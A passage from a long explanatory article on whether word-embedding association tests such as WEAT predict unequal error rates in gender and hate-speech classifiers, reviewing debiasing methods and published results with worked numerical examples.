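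3. The trained classifier relies on them.
4. That reliance produces unequal error rates for women and men.

If all four premises are true, biased embeddings make a biased classifier, but if any is false, we can't infer anything about the errors from a high WEAT score. Even if all four are true, a low WEAT score doesn't show that a classifier is unbiased, because the classifier may have acquired a bias from another source, such as its training labels.

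### Where the argument can fail

The association test may use words that reflect a different stereotype from the one behind the error-rate gap. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, point out that WEAT 7, which uses maths and arts words, measures a stereotype about school subjects. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had compared it with errors on WinoBias, a set of test sentences for coreference systems that covers stereotypes about professions, such as physician and secretary. Embeddings could place "algebra" closer to "he" than to "she" but "physician" equally close to both.

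The mismatch is worse for hate speech. The concern there is an association between one gender and hatefulness, but none of the three gender tests contains hateful words. Katô and Miyao therefore took their word lists from the tweets. They ranked words by how strongly each was linked to a label such as "hateful", dropped words found in fewer than ten tweets, and chose by hand from the 40 highest-ranked. Their test fits the task, but it requires the labelled data that WEAT was supposed to make unnecessary.

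Translating an association test can also make the two measures disagree. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found that in an existing Spanish version of WEAT, nearly all the nouns for science and for the arts, such as "ciencia" and "escultura", were grammatically feminine. Words that share a grammatical gender tend to have similar vectors, so the test partly measured grammar. The researchers replaced many of the nouns with adjectives that have both a masculine and a feminine form.

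Even well-chosen test words may rarely appear in the texts being classified. The biographies in Bias in Bios omit the sentence that states the occupation, so a nurse's biography may not contain "nurse", and the closeness of "nurse" to "she" then has no direct effect on the classifier's decision. Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019), in *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, scored each word in these biographies along a direction in GloVe vectors that separates pairs such as "he" and "she", then averaged the scores for each biography. Negative scores are male. Men's biographies averaged −0.166 and women's −0.138, and the two groups overlapped so much that a biography's average only weakly indicated the person's gender. About 95% of the words were neutral and diluted the effect of the gendered words, which on their own clearly separated women's biographies from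 men's.

But a classifier need not give all words equal weight. When Prost and colleagues trained a neural network to predict occupations from the same vectors, a second model correctly predicted the person's gender from the network's internal summary of the biography 86% of the time. The gender information reached the classifier mostly through pronouns and similar words rather than through stereotypes about neutral words.

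A classifier learns what to rely on from its training examples. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested the "bias transfer hypothesis", the idea that a language model's stereotypes carry over into the tasks it is later trained for. They trained RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, on biographies without pronouns and used regression to see what best explained the ratio of women's TPR to men's in each occupation. A 10% increase in women's share of an occupation's training biographies went with a 6.5% increase in the ratio. The model's own preference for "she" or "he" in sentences about the occupation mattered much less. A change in that preference as large as the one debiasing produced for nurses went with a 0.5% increase in the ratio. A regression can't prove what caused the gaps, but these results suggest that the classifier learned most of its bias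 from the biographies.

In toxicity classification, an association from the original model did seem to carry over. RoBERTa classified a text consisting only of the word "gay" as toxic. Steed and colleagues removed comments with such identity terms from the toxicity training data, but this reduced the bias only in a version of the model that had not been pretrained. They suspect that the pretrained version had already learned from the web that people often use "gay" as an insult.

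Finally, a classifier can rely on gendered words without making unequal errors. If the threshold is 0.5 and the other words in every engineer's biography add up to at least 0.9, adding 0.1 for "he" and subtracting 0.1 for "she" never changes an engineer's result. Two gendered cues can also cancel out, for example if female engineers lose 0.1 for the pronoun and gain 0.1 because they list more qualifications. The network of De-Arteaga and colleagues likewise used the word "women" in occupations with almost no TPR gap. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) proves that adding the same feature to one set of features can make decisions fairer, while adding it to another can make them less fair. A tester therefore can't judge the effect of a gendered component without knowing what other features the classifier has.

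### Two constructed cases

Two invented examples show that the measures can disagree completely, but not how often they do. In both examples, each word has a vector of two numbers, the first for gender and the second for occupation, with "he" at (1, 0) and "she" at (−1, 0).

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Vector for "engineer" | (0, 1) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Vector for "nurse" | (0, −1) | (−0.6, −0.8) |
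| Association score of "engineer" | 0 | 1.2 |
| Association score of "nurse" | 0 | −1.2 |
| WEAT effect size d | Undefined | 2 |
| Pronouns in the biographies | Kept | Deleted |
| TPR for male engineers | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| TPR for female engineers | 0.57 | 0.99 |
| TPR gap | −0.31 | 0 |

In Case A, the vectors for both occupation words are at right angles to the pronoun vectors, so all the associations are zero. A tester would reasonably report that the vectors contain no stereotype.

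Each biography consists of a pronoun and an occupation word, plus other text that shifts it randomly along the occupation axis. Before that shift, the two words average to (0.5, 0.5) for a male engineer and (−0.5, 0.5) for a female engineer. The classifier gives the gender axis a weight of 0.3 and the occupation axis a weight of 1, so male engineers have a mean score of 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.65 and female engineers −0.3 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.35. The random shifts add normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to the scores. The mean score is therefore 1.17 standard deviations above the threshold of 0.3 for men and 0.17 for women, which gives TPRs of 0.88 and 0.57.

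The classifier's weight on gender comes from the training data. If 84% of the engineers are men and 84% of the nurses are women, the pronoun helps identify the occupation when the rest of the text is unclear. The best linear classifier then gives the gender axis about 0.3 times the weight of the occupation axis. The embeddings contribute only the difference between "he" and "she", which almost any useful embeddings would have.

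Case B has strong word associations but no error-rate gap. "Engineer" is much closer to "he" than to "she", and "nurse" is much closer to "she". A d of 2 means little with only one word in each list, but the raw scores are also large (1.2 out of a possible 2). The company deletes the pronouns, and women and men in each occupation otherwise write alike, so every engineer's biography averages (0.6, 0.8) before the noise. With the same weights, noise and threshold as in Case A, the classifier recognises 99% of the women and 99% of the men. It does use the gender axis, but this adds the same 0.18 to every engineer's score.

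The classifier in Bias in Bios that averages word vectors works like these two but has many more dimensions. A pronoun is a much smaller part of a real biography than of these two-word ones, but training can compensate with a larger weight. That classifier also responded most to swapped pronouns, so the mechanism in Case A is realistic. Case B is less realistic because women's and men's biographies still differ after scrubbing.

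### The general rule for a linear classifier

The two cases follow from a short calculation with the linear score w · x + b, where x is a text's average vector and w contains the weights. Let m₁ be the average vector of all the female engineers' biographies and m₀ that of the male engineers' biographies. The constant b cancels out, so

mean score of female engineers − mean score of male engineers = w · (m₁ − m₀)

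In Case A, m₁ − m₀ is (−1, 0), and its dot product with the weights (0.3, 1) is −0.3. In Case B, m₁ − m₀ is (0, 0), so the dot product is zero whatever the weights are.

Each text is an average of word vectors, so the difference between the groups can be broken down further:

m₁ − m₀ = sum over all words v of (share of v in women's texts − share of v in men's texts) × vector of v

The difference in scores depends on the word vectors, the classifier's weights, and how word use differs between women's and men's texts. WEAT uses only the vectors of a few chosen words.

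*LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing a concept such as gender from embeddings, proves a related rule. Two groups have the same average vector if and only if every possible linear classifier gives them the same mean score. The calculation above proves one direction. The other holds because each coordinate of the vector is itself a linear score, so if all linear scores have equal means, all the coordinates do too.

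For error rates, however, the comparison has to be made among people with the same true occupation. In Case B, female and male engineers have the same mean score of 0.98, and female and male nurses the same mean score of −0.98. If 80% of the men in the data are engineers and 80% of the women are nurses, men average +0.59 overall and women −0.59, although both rate gaps are zero. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that this conflict is unavoidable. If the means are equal within each occupation, the overall difference is

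(share of women who are engineers − share of men who are engineers) × (engineers' mean score − nurses' mean score)

This is zero only if the shares are equal or the classifier can't distinguish the occupations on average. Otherwise, making the overall means equal would create differences within occupations. He and colleagues tested this on image embeddings from four models. In all four, information about the sensitive attribute remained within classes after the overall difference was removed.

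Equal numbers of women and men in each occupation remove this conflict but don't guarantee equal error rates. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018) states that in balanced data, a classifier oblivious to gender satisfies equal opportunity and equalized odds. This holds only if the classifier is oblivious to gender within each occupation. A program that answers "engineer" for all male engineers and female nurses, and only for them, gives that answer equally often for women and men. Its answers therefore don't reveal anyone's gender, yet its TPR is 1 for men and 0 for women.

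A difference in mean scores also doesn't determine the size of the gap. In Case A, lowering the threshold from 0.3 to −0.3 shrinks the TPR gap from −0.31 to about −0.01, because nearly all engineers then score above it. With the same vectors and weights, a threshold of 0.3 for men and 0 for women gives both groups a TPR of 0.88. Even when the means are equal, there can be a gap if one group's scores are more spread out. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) proves that, under certain assumptions, if log-linear models such as logistic regression can't predict gender from the vectors, a yes/no classifier's answers can't reveal it either. The paper advises extreme care in relying on such guarantees, even for simple classifiers.

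### Words, people and the direction of errors

WEAT also gives each target word equal weight, whether it appears in every biography or in none, while a rate gap gives each person equal weight. A rate gap can be converted into a number of applicants, but a WEAT effect size can't. If a classifier has a TPR gap of −0.10, a company with 1,000 qualified female applicants can expect to miss about 100 more of them than it would at the men's rate.

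The sign of one measure also does not determine the sign of the other. A positive d for engineers and nurses summarises one stereotype, but that stereotype can produce TPR gaps in opposite directions for the two occupations. A mirror-image scorer for nurses in Case A would recognise 88% of the female nurses and 57% of the male ones. The gaps would be −0.31 for engineers and +0.31 for nurses.

A stronger link between a class and a group can raise both the TPR and the FPR of that class for the group. Suppose a toxicity filter gives toxic comments an average score of 0.5 and harmless ones −0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.3 and a threshold of zero. It catches 95% of the toxic comments and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. If the filter associates women with abuse and adds 0.3 to the score of every comment about them, it catches more than 99% of the toxic comments about women but also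 flags 25% of the harmless ones. In Case A, the link between men and engineering also raises both rates for men. The classifier mislabels 1.5% of male nurses as engineers, but fewer than 0.1% of female nurses.

Real filters show similar conflicts. With unmodified fastText embeddings, the hate-speech classifiers of Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had a TPR gap of +6 points and a precision gap of −10 points (women minus men, by the target of the tweet). They caught a larger share of the hate speech aimed at women than at men, but their flags on tweets about women were less often correct. With word2vec, the TPR gap was the same but the precision gap was +4. If a tester reads a WEAT score simply as "biased against women", it cannot agree with both of the fastText classifiers' gaps.

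### Contradictions and answers to different questions

In Case B, the vectors associate engineers with men, and the classifier recognises female and male engineers equally often. These results don't contradict each other, because both are true of the same system. A contradiction arises when someone adds a prediction, for instance that a classifier built on these vectors will miss female engineers more often than male ones. The zero gap refutes that prediction but not the WEAT result. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues trace much of the trouble to this added prediction, and write that WEAT went from indicator to predictor by "a somewhat muddy logical journey".

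When WEAT and a rate gap disagree, there may be no mistake in either result. By contrast, if two audits report TPR gaps of −0.15 and +0.05 for the same classifier, threshold and population, at least one of them must be wrong or imprecise. The same is true if two programs calculate different association scores from identical vectors and word lists. In those cases it makes sense to look for a mistake or too small a sample.

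Lechner and colleagues prove that no fixed representation of people can guarantee equalized odds for two different tasks while allowing accurate predictions in both, if the correct answers in each task are related to group membership. In a hypothetical example, a representation is good enough to identify nurses, and a malicious lender uses it to give loans only to them. Among people who would repay, a larger share of women than men are nurses, so the lender's TPR is higher for women. The same representation may be fair when an honest lender uses it. Fairness in this sense depends on the task and the user's aim, and a test of the embeddings alone measures neither.

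### Stereotyped vectors as a harm in themselves

Word vectors may be unacceptable even when a classifier that uses them has no error-rate gap. Steed and colleagues consider the biases in language models harmful even before anyone applies the models to a task. The case for this view is strongest when a system uses the associations directly. A writing tool that suggests words close to "nurse", or a job site that ranks advertisements by their cosine with a user's profile, has no trained classifier between the vectors and the user. If "engineer" is closer to "he" than to "she", the site may rank engineering jobs lower for a woman whose profile says "she". Developers who publish embeddings also can't know who will use them or for what, so they have a reason to care about stereotypes that haven't yet caused errors in any classifier.

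Katô and Miyao find it unclear what harm intrinsic measures capture, and think this undermines the measures' validity. Lechner and colleagues ask whether a vector for "woman" that is closer to "nurse" than to "doctor" shows a bias in the representation or accurately reflects a bias in society. In historical research, removing the stereotype would destroy evidence of that social bias. Lechner and colleagues leave the question open and study the effect on decisions instead.

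The objection seems right for vectors that nobody sees and that only an occupation classifier uses. A stereotype in those vectors is a reason to check the classifier's decisions, and if a large enough check finds no gap, the stereotype has not caused that kind of harm. But if the company in Case B also used its vectors to match applicants with job advertisements, the classifier's zero gap would not show that the matching was unbiased.

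## What happens to one measure when the other is reduced

If stereotyped word vectors cause unequal error rates, removing the stereotypes from the vectors should narrow the gaps. Researchers have tested this with several kinds of debiasing. They have also tried the reverse, narrowing the gaps and then measuring stereotypes in the vectors. The experiments on classifiers date from 2018 to 2023 and use models much smaller than today's.

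### Hard debiasing

In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) proposed hard debiasing, the method that much of this work builds on. They applied it to word2vec vectors for 26,377 common words, all scaled to length 1. They first separated words with gender in their definition, such as "brother" and "businesswoman", from words that should be neutral, such as "nurse" and "shoes". The method then has three steps.

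The first step is to find a gender direction. Bolukbasi and colleagues took ten pairs of words, including "she" and "he", "daughter" and "son", and "Mary" and "John", and subtracted one word's vector from the other's in each pair. The ten differences are not quite parallel, partly because some of the words have other meanings, such as "man" in "to man a ship". The method therefore uses their first principal component, g, which captured most of the variation among them.

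The second step neutralises each neutral word. It subtracts the part of the vector that lies along g and rescales the rest to length 1:

new w = (w − (w · g)g) / length of (w − (w · g)g)

The invented vector for "engineer" in Case B is (0.6, 0.8), where the first number represents gender. Subtracting the gender part leaves (0, 0.8), and rescaling that to length 1 gives (0, 1).

The third step equalises pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather". It gives both words the average of their two vectors outside the gender direction, and puts them at equal distances on either side of zero along it. This corrects oddities in the original vectors, where even "male" was slightly on the female side, perhaps because of phrases like "male nurse".

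After these steps, every neutral word is equally close to both members of every equalised pair. "Babysit", for example, is as close to "grandfather" as to "grandmother". In a WEAT with neutralised target words and equalised pairs as attributes, every target word will score zero. Bolukbasi and colleagues' direct bias score, the average absolute cosine between the neutral words and g, also drops to zero. It had been 0.08 for 327 occupations.

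Equalising also removes legitimate differences between words. For example, English speakers "grandfather" a regulation but never "grandmother" one. Bolukbasi and colleagues offer a softer version of the method that keeps more of the original vectors for uses where these differences matter.

They also describe indirect bias, which links neutral words to each other through gender. "Receptionist" was much closer to "softball" than to "football", and they calculated that the gender direction accounted for 67% of its similarity to "softball". After hard debiasing, "receptionist" and "waitress" were no longer among the five occupations closest to the softball end of the softball-to-football scale, and "infielder" and "major leaguer" had moved up the ranking.

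Bolukbasi and colleagues expected that applications could use the new vectors without amplifying gender bias. They tested the vectors with crowd workers' ratings and standard embedding benchmarks, but did not measure a classifier's error rates. The invented cases suggest that a classifier using these vectors could still have an error-rate gap. Hard debiasing leaves "he" and "she" at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) because their definitions include gender, while it moves "engineer" to (0, 1) and "nurse" to (0, −1). These are the vectors of Case A, where no occupation leaned towards either gender but the classifier had a TPR gap of −0.31 because it used the pronouns.

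### What hard debiasing leaves in the vectors

*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) argued that hard debiasing mostly hides gender bias. After debiasing, "nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it remains close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", because the method changes most similarities between neutral words very little.

"Lipstick on a Pig" (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) took the 500 neutral words that leaned most towards "he" before debiasing and the 500 that leaned most towards "she", and sorted their debiased vectors into two clusters without using gender labels. The clusters matched the original leanings for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before debiasing. A classifier trained on the debiased vectors of 1,000 strongly leaning words correctly predicted the original leanings of 88.9% of 4,000 other words, compared with 98.3% before debiasing.

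A second method trains GloVe vectors from scratch and pushes gender into the last number of each vector, so that users can drop that number. In the same tests on this method, clustering recovered the original gender leaning for 85.6% of the words, and the classifier recovered it for 96.5%.

Not all of this recoverable gender information reflects prejudice. The words that leaned most towards "she" included "bra" and "breastfeeding", and those that leaned most towards "he" included "rookie" and "training camp". Useful embeddings should keep words about sport together, so a clustering program could separate many of these words even if nobody held stereotypes. The results for occupations are more worrying. An occupation's leaning had a correlation of 0.75 with the number of male-leaning words among its nearest neighbours before hard debiasing, and still 0.61 afterwards.

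Gonen and Goldberg also repeated the three gender tests from WEAT. For the maths and science tests, they used first names instead of words such as "girl" and "brother", which hard debiasing handles well. All three tests were still significant, with p-values of 0 for careers, 0.00016 for maths and 0.047 for science. A developer who tests hard-debiased vectors with equalised gender words will therefore find no association, even though a test with names may find a strong one.

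They warned that a CV classifier could still learn to favour men from the remaining cues, but they didn't train one.

### A classifier with debiased vectors

Prost and colleagues trained classifiers on the biographies from Bias in Bios, using a neural network with fixed GloVe vectors. They compared four versions: ordinary vectors, hard-debiased vectors, ordinary vectors with scrubbed biographies, and a variant called strong debiasing. Strong debiasing neutralises every word, including "he", "she" and "Mr". Both words in an equalised pair, such as "she" and "he", then have the same vector, so the network can't distinguish them, but the sentence keeps its structure.

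Their TPR gap is the mean absolute gap across the 28 occupations. They also froze each trained network and tested how well a second classifier could recover the person's gender from the network's internal summary of the biography.

| Version | Mean absolute TPR gap | Accuracy on occupations | Accuracy of gender recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vectors | 0.091 | 0.818 | 0.86 |
| Hard debiasing | 0.119 | 0.807 | 0.88 |
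| Scrubbing | 0.070 | 0.804 | 0.68 |
| Strong debiasing | 0.069 | 0.817 | 0.66 |

Hard debiasing made the TPR gap larger. Prost and colleagues report a 20% increase, but their figures give 31%. The 20% fits the gap in true-negative rates, which rose from 0.0031 to 0.0037 and is the same size as the FPR gap.

Hard debiasing may make the gender signal clearer. In ordinary word vectors, many neutral words lean slightly toward one gender, and averaging the words of each biography showed that these leanings partly mask the pronouns. Hard debiasing removes the leanings, so the only gender left along the gender direction comes from words like "she" and "Mr".

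This is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Those averages weight all words equally, but the network doesn't have to, and hard debiasing raised the recovery rate by only two points. Accuracy on occupations also fell, so the neutral words may have become less informative, leading the network to rely more on pronouns. The results also don't show how much the gap varies between training runs.

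Prost and colleagues also tested the parts of strong debiasing separately. When they only removed the gender direction from every word, the TPR gap was 0.103, above the 0.091 for ordinary vectors. When they only replaced the words in each pair with their average, the gap fell to 0.080. Removing the direction brings the direct bias score to zero for the whole vocabulary, but it did not make the classifier fairer. "He" and "she" also differ in directions other than g, so the network could apparently still tell them apart.

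Prost and colleagues didn't report WEAT, so the experiment doesn't show how far a WEAT score fell as the gap grew. We know only what hard debiasing guarantees for equalised pairs. Their data table appears to have its gender columns swapped, since it lists 11,637 female and 2,023 male surgeons, and far more male nurses than female ones. Swapped labels would not affect absolute gaps.

### Debiased language models

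Contextual models need other methods, because they have no fixed dictionary of vectors to edit. Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can It Go?*, compared three that change a language model before anyone trains it for a task:

- Context-debias retrains the model so that its vectors for stereotyped words such as "nurse" are at right angles to its average vectors for gender words. A penalty keeps the new vectors close to the old ones.
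- Sent-debias adapts hard debiasing to the vector of a whole sentence.
- Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) trains the model on text in which a program has swapped gendered words, so that "he" and "she" appear in the same contexts.

They measured the results with a version of SEAT that uses the vectors of individual words, and with the log probability bias score (LPBS), which doesn't use cosines at all. LPBS is based on how the model fills the gap in a sentence such as "___ is a nurse." For "she", the association is

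log(P(she, given "nurse") / P(she))

P(she) is the probability the model gives to "she" when the occupation is hidden too. Dividing by it keeps a model's general preference for "he" from looking like a stereotype about nurses. If "nurse" raises the probability of "she" from 0.3 to 0.6 and lowers that of "he" from 0.6 to 0.3, the associations are 0.69 and −0.69, a difference of 1.39. LPBS combines such differences over many stereotyped words and pairs of gender words.

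Tokpo and colleagues then trained each version of BERT to classify biographies from the seven most female and seven most male occupations.

| Version of BERT | SEAT effect size | LPBS | TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.675 | 1.301 | 0.135 |
| Context-debias | 0.260 | 1.650 | 0.140 |
| Sent-debias | 1.675 | 0.514 | 0.132 |
| CDA | 1.148 | 0.409 | 0.132 |

The margins of error on the TPR gaps are 0.02 to 0.03, so the differences between the gaps don't mean much. Context-debias lowered SEAT by more than 80% but raised LPBS by about a quarter. Sent-debias did not lower SEAT but more than halved LPBS. Someone could make either method look effective by reporting only the score it lowered.

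Context-debias is expected to score low on SEAT because it trains the vectors to have the cosines that produce a low score. CDA is a fairer test of whether intrinsic scores predict decisions, because it lowered both scores. Yet the TPR gap barely changed, and for ALBERT, a second language model, it rose from 0.138 to 0.142.

Tokpo and colleagues conclude that debiasing methods such as Sent-debias and Context-debias can hide bias, much as Gonen and Goldberg found for static vectors. They trained a classifier to predict gender from words like "mother" and then applied it to stereotyped words like "nurse". It predicted the stereotypical gender 78% of the time with the original BERT and 76% with Sent-debias, although with much lower confidence after debiasing. With Context-debias, the figure fell to 62%. That method seems to have removed some of the stereotype from BERT, but the TPR gap stayed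 the same.

One likely reason is that the biographies used for the final training still contained pronouns and names, and women and men were still unevenly split across occupations. Steed and colleagues had found that RoBERTa learned most of its bias from such data. A second reason may be that a classifier can nearly ignore explicit gender words and still recognise women's and men's occupations at different rates, because their biographies also differ in other ways. Swapping the gendered words in a biography changed the original classifier's predicted probability by 0.051 on average, but by only 0.007 with Sent-debias.

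Changes to the final training data did somewhat better. Scrubbing the biographies lowered the original BERT's TPR gap from 0.135 to 0.125, and adding gender-swapped copies lowered it to 0.122. These reductions are also within the margins of error. The effect was clearer in a second task, toxicity detection, where adding gender-swapped comments nearly halved the difference in FPR, from 0.118 to 0.065. The three methods that changed only the language model left it between 0.108 and 0.128.

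### Narrowing the gap first

Orgad and colleagues changed the biographies used to train RoBERTa, measured the classifier's gaps, and then examined its internal vectors. Subsampling removed biographies of the more common gender until each occupation had as many women as men. Oversampling repeated biographies of the less common gender to reach the same balance. They trained ten models on each version of the data.

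Their main measures of the vectors were CEAT, applied to names and to career and family words, and a score they call compression, which measures how easily a simple classifier can extract gender from the vectors. Suppose you have to send someone the gender of each person in a list, half of them women. Without any other information, this takes one bit per person. If the receiver has the model's vectors and can predict most of the genders from them, you can send a shorter message that mainly corrects mistakes. Compression is the length of the first message divided by the length of the second, so a value of 4 means that the vectors cut the message to a quarter of its length. The classifier starts with 2% of the data and has to predict the next batch at each stage, so compression is high only if gender is easy to learn from the vectors, not just present in them.

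Finally, they retrained only the last layer of each model, which turns a biography's vector into an occupation, on the original, unbalanced data. Both correlations in the table are between each occupation's TPR gap and its share of women.

| Training data | Correlation | Correlation after retraining the last layer | CEAT | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 4.12 |
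| Oversampled | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.29 | 8.52 |
| Subsampled | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 3.57 |
| Scrubbed | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.23 | 1.70 |

Subsampling cut the correlation from 0.76 to 0.32 and the sum of the absolute TPR gaps by a third, without lowering accuracy. CEAT scores did not reflect these reductions. Retraining the last layer then restored most of the correlation, so the vectors must still have contained the gender information that the classifier had stopped using.

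In an even simpler experiment, Orgad and colleagues kept the released RoBERTa model unchanged and trained only a classification layer on top. The correlation was 0.84 with the original biographies and 0.16 with subsampled ones. The language model was the same both times, so WEAT, CEAT or any other test of its vectors would have given identical results for the two classifiers, even though their patterns of error were very different.

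The effect of subsampling has been called superficial. That is a fair warning to anyone who plans to reuse the model for another task or retrain its last layer. But a company that uses the classifier unchanged after training it on subsampled data will get decisions with smaller error-rate gaps, which benefits the applicants it judges whatever bias remains in the model's vectors.

Compression was a better predictor than CEAT of how much bias would return. The usual measure of predictive strength is R², the share of the variation in one quantity that a linear fit on the other accounts for.

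| Bias in the classifier | R² with compression | R² with CEAT |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of gaps, before retraining | 0.046 | 0.042 |
| Correlation of gaps, after retraining | 0.304 | 0.049 |
| Sum of absolute TPR gaps, before retraining | 0.049 | 0.022 |
| Sum of absolute TPR gaps, after retraining | 0.449 | 0.036 |

Before retraining, compression was almost as uninformative as CEAT. It indicates what a new last layer could learn from the vectors, but little about the current layer's decisions. The pattern was similar but weaker with DeBERTa, another language model, where R² after retraining was 0.120 for the correlation and 0.200 for the sum.

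Compression also doesn't measure stereotypes. An untrained RoBERTa with random weights scored 5.61, higher than the model trained on the original biographies, presumably because its vectors reflected whether "he" or "she" was in the text. Unlike WEAT, compression requires real texts labelled by gender, though not by occupation.

### When both measures improve

In Orgad and colleagues' work, the measures agree most clearly for coreference resolution. They trained a system on text with gender-swapped copies and tested it on sentences in which a pronoun refers to someone with a stereotyped job. The gap between its scores on stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences fell from 6.6 to 2.3 points, while compression fell from 1.98 to 1.50 and CEAT from 0.35 to 0.27. Across all their coreference models, the score gap was more strongly correlated with compression (R² = 0.82) than with CEAT (R²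 = 0.25).

A difference between this task and occupation prediction probably explains the result. To decide whether "she" refers to the physician or the secretary, the system must compare the pronoun with each job word, so an association between "secretary" and "she" directly affects the answer. Orgad and colleagues measured compression on the vectors of those same job words, with the pronoun hidden. In occupation prediction, the classifier can use the pronoun in the biography itself, and the text it is given may not name the occupation.

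Swapping gender in the training data can also make debiased vectors useful. Park and colleagues trained three neural networks to detect sexist tweets, with either ordinary or hard-debiased word2vec vectors. The table shows the false positive equality difference, which for two groups of equal size is the size of the FPR gap.

| Network | Ordinary vectors | Debiased vectors | Ordinary vectors, swapped data added | Debiased vectors, swapped data added |
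|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 0.263 | 0.337 | 0.104 | 0.096 |
| Recurrent | 0.254 | 0.270 | 0.040 | 0.027 |
| Recurrent with attention | 0.306 | 0.330 | 0.098 | 0.059 |

On their own, the debiased vectors increased the difference in false positives in all three networks, as Prost and colleagues also found. The difference in false negatives grew in one network and shrank slightly in the other two. When the training data also included a gender-swapped copy of each tweet, the debiased vectors narrowed the gap further. In the plain recurrent network, the combination cut the difference in false positives by 89% and the difference in false negatives by 98%, while performance on the original test fell by 1.5%.

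Prost and colleagues' explanation of their own result could account for this reversal. Clear pronouns do harm if the network learns from the training data that "she" goes with sexist tweets. After the swap, "he" and "she" appear equally often with each label, so giving them weight does not help the network predict the label, and removing the leanings of the neutral words can only help. Park and colleagues' result shows that intrinsic debiasing can work under the right conditions, but because they did not report WEAT either, it does not show whether the size of a WEAT score matters.

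Tokpo and Calders took 21,499 biographies, sorted the occupations into mostly female and mostly male, and selected the texts to make the imbalance stronger. Then they used a dictionary method to add a gender-swapped copy of each text. The difference in true positive rate of a BERT classifier fell from 0.105 to 0.045, and the WEAT effect size of word2vec vectors trained on the same texts fell from 0.309 to 0.084.

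Both measures improved because the researchers changed the text that both models learned from. The vectors in the WEAT test were not part of the classifier, so the lower score can't have caused the smaller gap. The WEAT result is also weak evidence because the two lists of occupations contained only 11 and 9 words, and with lists that short, random splits often give effect sizes larger than 0.309.

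### Removing gender more thoroughly

Hard debiasing removes one direction, which the researcher defines with a few pairs of words. *Null It Out* (2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection, which finds the directions automatically. It works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors.
2. Remove from every vector the direction that this classifier uses.
3. Train a new classifier on what is left and remove its direction too.
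4. Continue until no linear classifier can predict gender better than chance.

The repetition is necessary because many directions can each carry part of the information. For two genders, each round removes one dimension. Developers can apply the method to word vectors or to the vector of a whole text. In the second case, a linear occupation classifier that takes the result as input can no longer detect gender, so there is most reason to expect both the intrinsic and extrinsic measures to fall. The proof by He and colleagues limits this expectation, because removing the overall difference between women and men can create differences within an occupation.

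WEAT scores can also fall after linear gender information has been removed. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared 35 rounds of the iterative method with a single projection based on the mean vectors of the two groups. The single projection removed linear gender information about as well and disturbed other relations between words less. The iterative method gave better WEAT scores, but most of its effects appeared after linear classifiers could no longer detect gender. According to the paper, the extra rounds are unlikely to be removing subtler forms of bias. If so, some of the improvement in WEAT may be a side effect of deleting dimensions.

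The neural networks in the biography experiments aren't linear, so they might still detect gender in vectors that pass a linear test for it. *Shielded Representations* (2023) presents a method to address this. The method trains a neural network to predict gender, then uses the network's gradients to decide what to remove from the vectors. The gradients show how a small change to a vector would alter the prediction.

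### Debiasing that survives further training

A developer releasing a fairer language model needs it to stay fairer after others train it for their own tasks. Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2021), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested this by training RoBERTa on one dataset with a debiasing method, then on another without it. They judged the results by errors in the final task and did not run association tests.

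For gender, they split the biographies in half. On the first half, they trained a second model to predict each person's gender from RoBERTa's vectors, and trained RoBERTa to prevent this. They then trained RoBERTa on the other half in the ordinary way.

| Training | Mean TPR gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Second half only, no debiasing | 13.83 |
| Both halves, no debiasing | 12.59 |
| Both halves, debiasing in the first round | 11.99 |
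| Second half only, with debiasing | 9.61 |

In Jin and colleagues' experiment, the error-rate gap fell from 13.83 to 11.99 points, which they present as a success. Two thirds of that reduction also occurred without debiasing, because the model had been trained on more biographies. Debiasing itself contributed 0.6 points, about as much as the results vary from run to run (the standard deviation is 0.5).

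The results for hate speech are more convincing. The bias there was a tendency to flag harmless sentences that mention groups such as Muslims. The first round of training penalised the model for relying on any of 25 group names. On template sentences, the summed differences in false positive rate were 21.5 with no first round, 17.7 after a first round without debiasing and 10.0 after one with it. Because of the penalty, the second round of training also had little tendency to increase the importance of those names again.

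Jin and colleagues found that the penalty that worked on a list of 25 words did not work for gender, perhaps because the signs of gender in a biography are spread over much more of the text. How much the debiasing carried over also depended on the second task. When they trained a model on biographies and then on coreference resolution, debiasing during the first stage reduced the difference in score between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences from 10.5 to 9.3 points. The difference was smaller still, at 8.0 points, for a model not trained on biographies.

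## Whether the two measures rise and fall together across many models

The debiasing experiments each compared a few versions of a system, too few to show whether WEAT predicts a classifier's gaps in general. Correlation studies measure an association score and a gap for each of dozens or hundreds of models, then check whether models with higher scores also have larger gaps.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues carried out the best-known study of this kind. WEAT was already a routine tool, and they counted 34 papers at the main language technology and fairness conferences that had used it or its sentence version, SEAT, since January 2020.

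### Making embeddings more and less biased

Measuring the correlation requires many embeddings with different levels of bias. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues used two methods to create them from word2vec and fastText embeddings, making some variants less stereotyped than the originals and others more stereotyped.

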